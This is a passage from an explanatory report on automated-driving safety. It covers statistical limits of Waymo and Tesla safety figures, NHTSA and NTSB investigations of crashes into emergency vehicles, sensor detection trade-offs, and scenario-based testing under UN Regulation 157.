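Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated a rate from the fatal crashes alone. Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while American drivers cover about 80 million miles for each death. Waymo's rate appears worse, but two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% of the human rate to four and a half times as high. The two rates are also not directly comparable, because Waymo's counts every fatal crash that involved one of its cars, while the human rate counts each death once, however many cars were in the crash.

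### How an average hides a rare failure

The invented system from earlier in the report has 40 injury crashes per 100 million miles, five of them at emergency scenes. If it handled those scenes as well as human drivers, it would have 36. Chance alone typically moves a count of 40 up or down by about six, so nobody could find the failure by watching the total.

Crashes at emergency scenes would have to be counted separately. Waymo's 11 crash types mostly describe how the vehicles met or what kind of road user was involved, so a robotaxi that hit the back of a parked fire engine would probably appear as one more front-to-rear crash. Even a separate count would reveal little at first. Over its first 20 million miles, the invented fleet would average one crash at an emergency scene and have a 37% chance of none. To show that it did no worse than human drivers, who crash at one scene in 10,000,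 it would have to pass 30,000 scenes without a crash. That would take 300 million miles, which is one reason developers also stage rare scenes in simulation and on test tracks.

Many failures injure no one, so injury counts miss them. Suppose that one in 500 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injures a child. The 19 passes that Austin's schools documented would then have had about a 96% chance of injuring no one. Counting violations therefore reveals this failure much earlier than counting injuries.

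Waymo's hub also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the car's behaviour may have contributed. Police data leave out vehicles that weren't touched too, so the comparison is fair. But the exclusion means Waymo's crash rate doesn't change when a robotaxi stops in a bad place and two other cars collide while avoiding it. The rate also doesn't change when a robotaxi delays an ambulance.

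These omissions matter more for automated cars than for human drivers, because the two fail in different situations. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which an automated vehicle crashes or disengages would be routine for a human. Crash categories based on what goes wrong for human drivers are poorly suited to finding such failures.

### New software, new roads and shared faults

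Waymo's hub combines crashes from every software release. The company says this is normal in safety research and that recent miles count for more because the fleet has grown. But recent miles are still too small a share of the total to reveal a sudden change. If a bad update had doubled the injury rate for the whole of the second quarter of 2026, the overall reduction would have been 79% instead of 82%.

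Koopman proposes that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates, counting safety miles again from zero. This is practical at least for injuries. Waymo has said its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about three, so a week of driving would be enough to show that cars running a new release still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about a month with no serious injuries. For deaths it would take almost a year and a half, and Waymo would have changed the software again by then.

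The record also applies only to the kinds of roads on which it was collected. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence of how its cars behave there, including at the closed lanes that led to the 2026 recall. Liu similarly points out that most of Waymo's miles had been on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The benchmark partly addresses this by excluding human freeway crashes too, but it can't show what would happen on faster roads or in snow, which is rare in the cities on the hub.

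Remote workers advise the cars when the driving software is uncertain. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, has noted that this help could affect estimates of how safe the cars are. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more of these workers, its old crash rate might no longer hold.

The statistics above also assume that crashes are independent. This is roughly true of human drivers, since one driver's mistake seldom causes other drivers to make the same one, but cars with the same software can all fail at once. When traffic lights went dark in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and jammed major intersections.

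If each car in a fleet of 4,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, and the stalls are independent, about four cars stall each day and the operator learns the rate within weeks. If instead a shared fault has a one in 1,000 chance each day of stalling all 4,000 cars, the long-run average is still four a day, but the operator has a 69% chance of seeing no stalls in a year. When the fault does occur, 4,000 stalled cars take up road space in the city at the same time.

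When faults are shared, the number of releases can matter more than the number of miles. Suppose a company has issued ten releases and none had a serious fault. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the underlying rate of faulty releases could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that ten releases in a row would have no serious fault (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the company drove the tenth release another 100 million miles, it would learn more about that release but almost nothing about the eleventh.

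### Why driver assistance figures are weaker evidence

Makers of driver assistance systems also publish impressive figures. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised), the company's more advanced system. Drivers using it went about 1.5 million miles between minor collisions, compared with 0.23 million for the average driver, and Tesla concluded that the system is about seven times safer.

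But a person was supervising for all those miles. If the system fails to notice a fire engine and the driver brakes in time, the trip counts as safe. The figures therefore measure the driver and the system together, and a good result could come from a good system or from drivers who keep correcting a bad one. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends also reporting how often drivers intervene and how many near misses occur.

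Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and many may prefer to use it on easy roads. In the following invented example, the system makes driving 10% more dangerous on both easy and hard roads.

| | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, freeways | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Crashes per million miles, city streets | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Share of miles on freeways | 30% | 90% |
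| Crashes per million miles, all roads | 2.25 | 0.83 |

The maker could truthfully report 63% fewer crashes with the system on, simply because people use it mostly on freeways.

The average driver's car is also a poor comparison, because it may be old and lack modern safety features. Comparing a new automated car with it can therefore hide the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen describe. If the new car's other features cut crashes by 20% and the automation then raises them by Goodall's 11%, the combined rate is 0.80 × 1.11, or about 0.89 of the average, which the maker can advertise as 11% fewer crashes.

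An effect of that size can't explain Waymo's 82%, as the Swiss Re comparison with newer cars confirms. It could easily explain a small advantage for a driver assistance system. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare the same cars with the system on and off, on similar roads and with similar drivers.

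## Crashes into stationary emergency vehicles

In January 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit the back of a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. More such crashes followed, and NHTSA investigated them from 2021 to 2024. Its documents describe what the cars and drivers were doing in the last seconds before impact, which average crash rates can't show. They also help determine whether Tesla could have foreseen the crashes, and whether the car or the driver supervising it was at fault.

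### The Culver City crash

The fire engine stood diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 because of an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway. Its emergency lights were flashing, as were those of a police car on the shoulder. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, reconstructed the crash in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). The Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved into the next lane to get around the fire engine. Autopilot no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated towards the 80 mph cruising speed the driver had set. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. The automatic emergency brakes never came on, and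 the car hit the fire engine at 31 mph. Nobody was in the fire engine, and the driver reported no injuries.

An alert driver could have stopped. From 21 mph, a person who takes a second and a half to react needs about 70 feet to stop, and the Tesla covered between 115 and 150 feet after the other vehicle moved away. The warning came too late, when the car was about 22 feet from the fire engine and needed twice that distance for braking alone.

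The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he never saw the fire engine. In 29 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, but the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel at that traffic speed.

The NTSB's probable cause had three elements: the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, a design that let him stop paying attention, and his use of the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. The NTSB did not include the car's failure to detect a fire engine, which it treated as a known limitation. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the car in front moves out of the way.

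In response, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that its owners had driven billions of miles on Autopilot and that its quarterly data indicated that they "remain safer than those operating without assistance". Even if that was correct, an overall safety record does not show how often Autopilot will fail to detect a stationary fire engine.

### How 11 crashes became 467

By August 2021, NHTSA had identified 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) opened an investigation covering about 765,000 cars. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation to cover 16 crashes and about 830,000 cars.

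The published casualty figures seem to contradict one another, mainly because they count different things.

| Date | Crashes counted | Number | Injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Emergency scenes | 11 | 17 | 1 |
| June 2022 | Emergency scenes and road maintenance trucks | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| April 2024 | Front of the Tesla hit anything in its path | 211 | 49 | 14 |
| April 2024 | The 211 above, plus two kinds of road departure | 467 | 54 | 14 |

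NHTSA's count of crashes rose between 2021 and 2022, while its count of injuries fell. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) reports that the agency added six crashes. It also removed one, in Laguna Beach, because the vehicle that the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with its lights off. Removing that crash may account for some of the drop in injuries, which the agency doesn't explain.

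The 2024 figures cover much more than emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes, of which 211 involved a Tesla hitting a vehicle, object or person in its path. The agency doesn't say how many of these were emergency vehicles. Its table also lists injuries only for the 143 frontal crashes up to August 2022, so the total of 49 injuries is probably too low for all 211. The 2022 figures of 15 injured and one killed are therefore still the only ones available for people hurt by these Teslas at emergency scenes.

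According to the 2022 document, forward collision warnings sounded in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, which left the driver no real chance to take over. The investigation still covered these crashes because the agency had asked Tesla about any crash in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds.

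In the crashes captured on video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 760 feet in that time and can stop in less than half that distance, including the distance it covers while the driver reacts. All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, which Tesla considered suitable for Autopilot, so confining the system to such roads would not have prevented any of them.

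NHTSA found a defect in Autopilot because attentive drivers could have avoided the crashes into emergency vehicles. It didn't calculate whether Teslas on Autopilot had more of these crashes per mile than human drivers do. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and a pattern of "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to pay attention.

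The investigation also weakened Tesla's defense of its overall safety record. Tesla mostly learned of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes American police recorded in 2021. If a maker compared its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes, a car of average safety would look more than five times as safe as it was. The gap matters less when comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off, since both counts omit minor crashes, but that comparison is still skewed because people use Autopilot on easier roads.

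### Why a car can miss a fire engine

Part of the explanation is the way radar works. A car's radar measures the distance to an object and how fast that distance is changing. For an object straight ahead,

object's speed = car's speed + rate of change of distance

If a car travelling at 30 metres per second gains 10 metres each second on a truck, the truck is moving at 20 metres per second. If it gains 30 metres each second on a fire engine, the fire engine is stationary. But the same subtraction also gives a speed of zero for overhead signs, bridges, guard rails and manhole covers. Many automotive radars could barely measure height, so a sign above the lane and a stopped truck in the lane could produce similar readings.

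Engineers therefore often designed cruise control to ignore stationary radar returns unless the camera confirmed an obstacle or the radar had earlier detected the object moving. This works in ordinary traffic, where a car that stops ahead was usually moving when the radar first detected it, but it works badly for a fire engine that was already parked when it came within radar range.

The NTSB's report doesn't establish whether such filtering delayed detection in Culver City. According to the report, Tesla's emergency braking required the radar and the camera to agree. Tesla told investigators that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system's recognition of a threat.

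Fire crews often park their engine at an angle, called a fend-off angle, so that it shields them from traffic while they work. The camera of an approaching car then captures an unusual shape, made up of part of the back and part of the side, and the flat, angled side can reflect much of the radar signal away from the car. In an August 2021 letter, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how Autopilot detected vehicles parked this way, as well as flashing lights, flares, cones and reflective vests, and how low light affected its performance.

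The vehicle in front can also hide the fire engine until that vehicle swerves away, as happened in Culver City. Engineers call this a cut-out, and many makers find it difficult to handle. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, included cut-outs when it tested driver assistance systems on ten models in 2018. According to the NTSB, several models performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles.

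Late cut-outs can't explain most of the crashes. NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes it analysed. The time was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 where it was at least ten, and under two seconds in only eight.

### Experiments with flashing lights

Flashing emergency lights can make a vehicle harder for software to recognise. An object detector is a program that finds things in a camera image and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 1. The driving software ignores anything that scores below a chosen threshold. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) put flashing lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with cameras from seven driver assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They ran four common detectors on the footage.

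The detectors recognised the car in the Tesla footage with confidence above 0.9 when its lights were off, but their scores fluctuated when the lights were on, falling below 0.4 in three detectors. One detector scored the car at 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. Glare from the lights had changed the car's colours in the image.

In another test, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the rhythm that a light sensor recorded from the lamps. Driving software that waits for one second of uninterrupted detection before braking would never brake if the lights pushed the score below the threshold every three-quarters of a second. Many systems use tracking software to follow an object from frame to frame, which ought to bridge such gaps, but the three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried failed to bridge them.

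The effect varied with the lights. One detector still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with a blue set, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a red and blue set. The effect was also stronger in the dark. When the researchers filmed a car every 15 minutes as daylight faded, the same detector's lowest score fell from 0.95 in the brightest light to 0.59 in the dark.

These experiments show that flashing lights can keep camera-based software from detecting a car, but not that they caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to Tesla's own detectors and used publicly available ones instead. The Culver City crash happened at 8:40 in the morning, when glare should have mattered least. Most of the first 11 crashes were after dark, which fits the idea that the lights were to blame, but drivers also see less and get more tired at night. NHTSA told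 the researchers that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights in certain circumstances.

Feldman and colleagues also built a fix that filters out the glare and adds a second detector trained on images of emergency lights. It raised the average confidence of two of the detectors by 0.20 and their lowest confidence by 0.33, and ran fast enough for use in a moving car. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who was not involved, thought the research appeared "sound", according to a *Wired* article reposted by Wancore. If university researchers could achieve this with public data, a carmaker with millions of vehicles collecting video could probably do better.

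### Braking for things that aren't there

The simplest way to stop a car hitting fire engines is to make it brake whenever it might be approaching one. Feldman and colleagues point out that a system with a lower confidence threshold detects more real vehicles but also makes more false detections. The number of false detections depends on how rare real obstacles are.

Suppose a car passes a million harmless stationary objects for every real obstacle in its lane, and its software mistakes one harmless object in 100,000 for an obstacle. The number of needless brakings for each real obstacle is

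1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

Even if the software never misses a real obstacle, it needs to brake only one in every 11 times that it does. To raise that to one in two, the software could mistake no more than one harmless object in a million for a real obstacle.

Ten needless brakings may still be a good bargain. If M is the harm from missing an obstacle and F the harm from braking for nothing, and p is the probability that the object is real, the car does less expected harm by braking when

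p × M > (1 − p) × F

If hitting a fire engine does 1,000 times as much harm as braking needlessly, the car should brake even when the chance of a real obstacle is only about one in 1,000. But the harm from needless braking varies. Sudden braking is nearly harmless on an empty road and can cause a serious crash when a truck is following closely. Drivers also notice every needless braking, whereas most will never come close to hitting a fire engine, so a manufacturer that wants to please its customers may set too high a probability threshold for braking.

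Using two sensors helps, but the result depends on how engineers combine them. In the next example, the two sensors' errors are independent. Each sensor detects 95% of real obstacles and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless objects as an obstacle.

| When the car brakes | Real obstacles detected | Needless brakings per real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone, reports an obstacle | 95% | 1,000 |
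| Both sensors agree | 90% | 1 |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 99.75% | about 2,000 |

Requiring agreement between the radar and camera, as Tesla's emergency braking did in Culver City, almost eliminates false alarms but doubles the share of real obstacles that the car misses. The two sensors' errors are also unlikely to be independent at an emergency scene. If the radar software discounts stationary objects and flashing lights disrupt the camera's detection, both can miss the same fire engine.

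Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error at once. Lidar, which Waymo uses, measures distances with laser light and can distinguish a sign above the road from a truck on it by height and shape. The trade-off therefore results partly from the hardware a maker chose.

Needless braking, which drivers call phantom braking, has also led to investigations. In February 2022, while the emergency vehicle investigation was under way, NHTSA opened another into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking for no apparent reason, and the total reached 758 within a few more months. Tesla had stopped fitting radar to new cars of both models in North America in 2021 and relied on cameras instead. The agency was thus investigating Tesla for both too little braking and too much. It also opened a similar investigation into some Honda models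 in February 2022.

Ford dealt with the trade-off by accepting more missed obstacles. Its BlueCruise driver assistance system lets people take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night on freeways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in all. NHTSA opened an investigation that April and upgraded it in January 2025 to cover about 129,000 vehicles. The agency found that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above, to limit false braking. This choice is defensible only if the driver is really watching, and it leaves the driver solely responsible for avoiding the most violent crashes at freeway speeds.

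### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

The Culver City driver had taken his hands off the wheel, but the later crashes show that making drivers hold it is not enough. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the 16, and in all 11 the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact. None of these drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. In nine cases the car gave no reminder to pay attention before the final minute, and in four of those it gave none at all.

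The NTSB had identified this weakness after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida in 2016. It concluded that pressure on the wheel was a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In 2017 it recommended that six carmakers find better ways to tell whether drivers were engaged. By the time of the Culver City report in August 2019, all but Tesla had replied.

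A car with a supervising driver crashes only if the system fails and the driver misses the failure, but drivers pay less attention as systems improve. Suppose an owner passes one emergency scene a year. If his system fails at every second scene, he stays wary and misses only one failure in 500, so he crashes at one scene in 1,000. With a better system that fails at one scene in 50, he might see one failure in half a century. He learns to trust it and misses one failure in five, so he crashes at one scene in 250, which is four times as often even though the system is 25 times as reliable.

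These numbers are invented, but NHTSA found much the same mechanism in Autopilot. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and stopped steering if they pushed hard enough. The competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. The agency thought Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving, and that the name Autopilot encouraged them to trust it too much.

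Ford's BlueCruise monitors drivers' eyes, but two fatal crashes of this kind happened while it was in use. That is too few to compare BlueCruise with Autopilot, but it shows that eye monitoring isn't enough to prevent such crashes. A person can look at the road and still fail to notice that the car ahead isn't moving, especially on a dark freeway where cars almost never stop.

### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

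A driverless car can't hand a doubtful situation over to a driver, so it is more likely to slow down or stop. That makes a high-speed crash into a fire engine less likely, but the car may stop in the path of an ambulance or drive slowly into a scene where firefighters are working.

In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison published a letter to the companies that develop driverless cars. NHTSA announced that over several months it had found a "clear pattern" of these vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that a Waymo had blocked an ambulance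 in Austin in March, and that officials in Austin and San Francisco had complained that the cars' behaviour was "backsliding".

NHTSA's letter called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the cars work as designed but not well enough. Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases", and noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed. He told companies to focus their resources on fixing the problem. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) described the end of July as the deadline for companies to present solutions. Carrier Management reported only that the agency would schedule meetings by then to ask for solutions.

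Morrison was right about edge cases, at least for a large fleet. If there are 100 emergency scenes per million miles, as assumed earlier, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter one a year. Waymo's fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, would encounter over 400 a week. A company can therefore have plenty of opportunity to learn from events that each driver rarely sees.

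The harm is hard to measure because it mostly falls on the person waiting for the ambulance. Suppose each minute of delay raises a patient's risk of dying by one in 1,000, averaged over all emergency calls. If robotaxis delay 500 ambulances by two minutes each, one more patient can be expected to die, even if the fleet records no crashes. Someone who judges the cars by total harm should include that death, but would need data from ambulance services to do so.

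Driverless cars also have to obey people who direct traffic, and one of Waymo's failed to on May 8, 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), officers were controlling an intersection by hand, and the car stopped when one signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

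*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo traced the crash to software that didn't reliably keep the stop command in force while the officer was out of sight. Waymo knew of no other crash with this cause. On November 19, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. According to The Straits Times, it had finished updating the cars on November 6, almost six months after the crash. At its usual pace, the fleet would have driven about 100 million miles in that time, while at least some of the cars still had the fault.

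One linked crash over that distance would barely affect Waymo's overall record. But recognising a hand signal is useless if the car loses track of it when a truck passes, which is foreseeable when an officer is standing in a busy intersection. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan sees a wider difficulty with situations where the police need drivers to set aside the usual rules. He contrasts a Waymo that tried to get past a police rolling roadblock on a California freeway with his own first experience of one, when he slowed down without knowing what it was.

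Only one of the cars in the Waymo and Culver City crashes had a driver, but in both cases another vehicle hid something important, and the car moved forward because it detected nothing in its way. A careful human driver remembers an officer's instruction after losing sight of the officer, and suspects that a vehicle ahead swerved for a reason.

### Whether the machine or the supervision failed

Tesla could foresee both parts of the Autopilot failure. Its manual warned of the kind of crash that happened in Culver City, and the NTSB had told Tesla in 2017 that its check on drivers' attention was poor. The manual doesn't do much to excuse Tesla, because a printed warning about a specific crash is good evidence that the maker expected it but does little to prevent it. The Culver City driver, like many drivers, had received the manual and not read it.

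Whatever Tesla should have known in 2018, four of the 16 crashes had happened by the end of January 2020, which was enough to make this a known failure before the other 12 occurred.

Drivers were still responsible for braking, but NHTSA said in 2022 that misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the manufacturer could foresee the misuse from the system's design. These crashes happened only when both the car and the driver failed, so improving either could have prevented many of them.

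Keeping the driver attentive is more broadly useful than teaching the car to recognise fire engines, because it also helps with turning trucks, pedestrians and hazards that nobody has thought of yet. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes included one involving a turning truck in Virginia and one involving a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, and an attentive driver could have seen both. That is a good reason to start with supervision. But experience with BlueCruise suggests that even a monitored driver will miss some stopped cars, so a maker that relies on supervision still has reason to improve detection wherever it can do so without too much false braking.

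A driverless car has no driver who could supervise it better. When the Waymo moved off without the officer's permission, any passengers in it had no duty to be watching him.

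## How driving systems are tested for rare scenarios

One of Waymo's cars moved off and hit another vehicle, which is how the company learned that its software could lose track of a police officer's stop signal. To find such failures before release, makers stage rare situations, mostly in simulation and sometimes on a test track. How well these tests work affects what anyone can fairly demand of makers, because they deserve less blame for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

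### Why more miles are not enough

The invented system meets 100 emergency scenes per million miles and has an injury crash in one of every 2,000. In a million miles of road testing, it would have about a 5% chance of an injury crash at one of those scenes, even if the safety driver never stepped in. If its engineers instead staged 2,000 scenes with the same mix of conditions, the chance of at least one such crash would be 63%.

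Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, say that proving safety by road driving before mass deployment is impractical, because makers can afford only a limited amount of it and it may endanger the public. They write that matching the average German driver means having fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, a maker would need 300,000 hours without an accident to show that, or about four months of nonstop driving by 100 cars. A large company could manage this, but it would learn only the overall accident rate, and its cars would have encountered few rare scenarios, such as meeting a fire engine.

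Near misses provide more information than crashes. If the invented system brakes dangerously late at one emergency scene in 40, a million miles would include two or three such events, and an attentive safety driver would probably report them. But engineers have to find near misses in the recordings too. According to *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), existing methods for predicting when a crash is likely tend either to be too cautious or to overlook dangerous moments.

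Rarity also makes it harder to train the software. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why. A machine-learning system improves by adjusting itself in whatever direction a batch of examples suggests on average. Uneventful driving contributes almost nothing to the average when the goal is to avoid crashes, but it does add noise. If ρ is the share of examples in which safety is at stake, then

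V(all examples) ≥ V(critical examples only) / ρ

where V is the variance of the training signal, a measure of its noise. If one example in a million is critical, training on everything is at least a million times as noisy. The result assumes that uneventful examples are as noisy as critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider realistic early in training. The obvious remedy is to train on the critical examples alone, but somebody has to identify them first, and they have to include near misses as well as crashes so that the software also learns from its successes.

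### Where scenarios come from

Scenario-based testing starts with a list of situations, drawn from crash records and recordings of driving. Crash records show what has already hurt people, but they mostly reflect the mistakes of human drivers. The recordings also capture near misses. The largest American study to make such recordings, SHRP2, equipped the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers with cameras and radar and followed them for two years.

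Turning such recordings into tests takes a lot of work. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, looked for cases in which another car had abruptly moved into the driver's lane. A search of SHRP2 returned 685 events. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of them and kept 51, of which Olleja and colleagues could use 38. Because the radar data were poor, someone had to draw a box around the other car in the video by hand. The recordings contain relatively few examples of the opposite manoeuvre, a cut-out like the one in Culver City.

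Experts fill some of the gaps by asking what could go wrong. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, warns that a new combination of ordinary things may be difficult for a driving system. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign, let a pedestrian who is resting a hand on its pole cross if he wants to, and then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it around. The training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps too few examples that show the difference between these two scenes.

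Engineers then make each situation more precise. They begin with a description in words, such as "a parked fire engine comes into view when the car ahead changes lane". Next they list everything that can vary and give each item a range of values. Finally they pick one value from each range to produce a concrete test that a simulator or track crew can run.

### The fire engine scenario worked through

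The ranges and values below are invented, but many of the items come from the parameter list in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs approval of systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads without supervision.

| What varies | Range | One concrete run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of both moving vehicles | 15–35 metres per second | 30 (67 mph) |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1–3 seconds | 2 seconds |
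| When the vehicle ahead starts to move out | 1–5 seconds before it would hit the fire engine | 2 seconds |
| Its sideways speed | 0.5–3 metres per second | 1.5 |
| Its type | Small car to truck | Large SUV, 5 metres long |
| Angle of the fire engine | 0–60 degrees | 30 degrees |
| Share of the lane blocked | 50–100% | 100% |
| Daylight | Full sun to unlit night | Unlit night |
| Emergency lights | Off, or various colours and rhythms | Red and blue, flashing |
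| Road surface | Dry to icy | Dry |

If engineers try five values of each of these ten items, they get 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, concrete tests. Running them all would take more than 1,300 years on a track at 20 a day, or about ten days in a simulator at a million a day.

To find out whether the car could stop in the chosen run, we can use a driver model from the regulation. The model's driver notices the SUV leaving once its centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of the lane. He takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the braking builds up over another 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared. Since braking is on average half as strong while it builds up, we can treat half of the 0.6 seconds as lost. At speed v and full braking a, the stopping distance is very nearly

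d = v × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + v² / 2a

At 30 metres per second this gives 43.5 + 59.2, or about 103 metres.

The car has 125 metres to stop in, counting the 60-metre gap to the SUV, the SUV's 5-metre length and the 60 metres between the SUV and the fire engine. Without braking, it would reach the fire engine in 4.2 seconds. It can stop with 22 metres to spare, a distance it covers in about 0.7 seconds at its initial speed.

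| Change to the run | Available | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 m | 103 m | Stops with 22 m to spare |
| Speed of 60 km/h (37 mph) | 72 m | 42 m | Stops with 29 m to spare |
| Gap of one second | 95 m | 103 m | Hits at 24 mph |
| Slippery road, braking at 4 m/s² | 125 m | 156 m | Hits at 35 mph |

The calculation assumes that the driver recognises the fire engine as soon as the SUV starts to leave. If a car's software could not recognise it until the SUV had moved 1.5 metres to the side, the car would lose another 0.75 seconds, which would use up the whole margin. But software can react faster than a person. A car that began braking half a second after the SUV started to leave, instead of 1.15 seconds, would gain about 20 metres. Keeping a longer gap also helps, even when the sensors are slow, so a maker doesn't need perfect recognition of fire engines to make this crash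 unlikely.

### What counts as a pass

No car can avoid every crash, so a test needs a rule that separates system failures from unavoidable crashes. Under Regulation 157, the system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and driver models like the one above help authorities decide which collisions are preventable. If a competent and careful driver could have stopped in time, the system must do so too. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the same distinction for motorway driving.

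For speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation's guidance treats all collisions with a stopped vehicle after a cut-out as preventable if the car keeps a two-second gap. The formula gives the same result. At 60 km/h, the model driver would have room to stop even if the SUV moved out a quarter of a second before impact, which is too late for any SUV to avoid the fire engine itself. At 67 mph, the model driver has room to stop only if the SUV starts moving out at least 1.3 seconds before impact. A collision after a very late swerve by the SUV at freeway speed might therefore count as unpreventable, and a car that hit the fire engine would pass.

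The result depends on how well the model represents a careful driver. Olleja and colleagues tested the regulation's two driver models on the 38 near misses. The model used above generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The second model generally braked much earlier, apparently because it overreacted to small sideways movements. Choosing only near misses favours the human drivers, who had all avoided a crash, but this can hardly explain the first model's three crashes in 38, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The first model seems too lax a benchmark and the second too strict, at least when a car cuts in. The study didn't cover cut-outs, where the two models are closer. With full braking, the stricter model would need at least 105 metres in the fire engine run, compared with 103 for the other.

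A pass or fail test also discards information, because a car that stops one metre from the fire engine gets the same result as one that stops 22 metres away. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can define correct driving completely. For example, a car might rightly run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. The paper therefore scores each simulated run by how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision, and estimates how often the score would fall below a safe limit in normal traffic. This is more useful than pass or fail for known failures, because engineers who saw several narrow passes in the dark would know to investigate those conditions.

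A pass criterion also has to discourage unnecessary braking, because a system that stopped for everything would do well in the fire engine test. Such a system would fail another test in Regulation 157, in which the car must not brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch.

### Simulation, track and road

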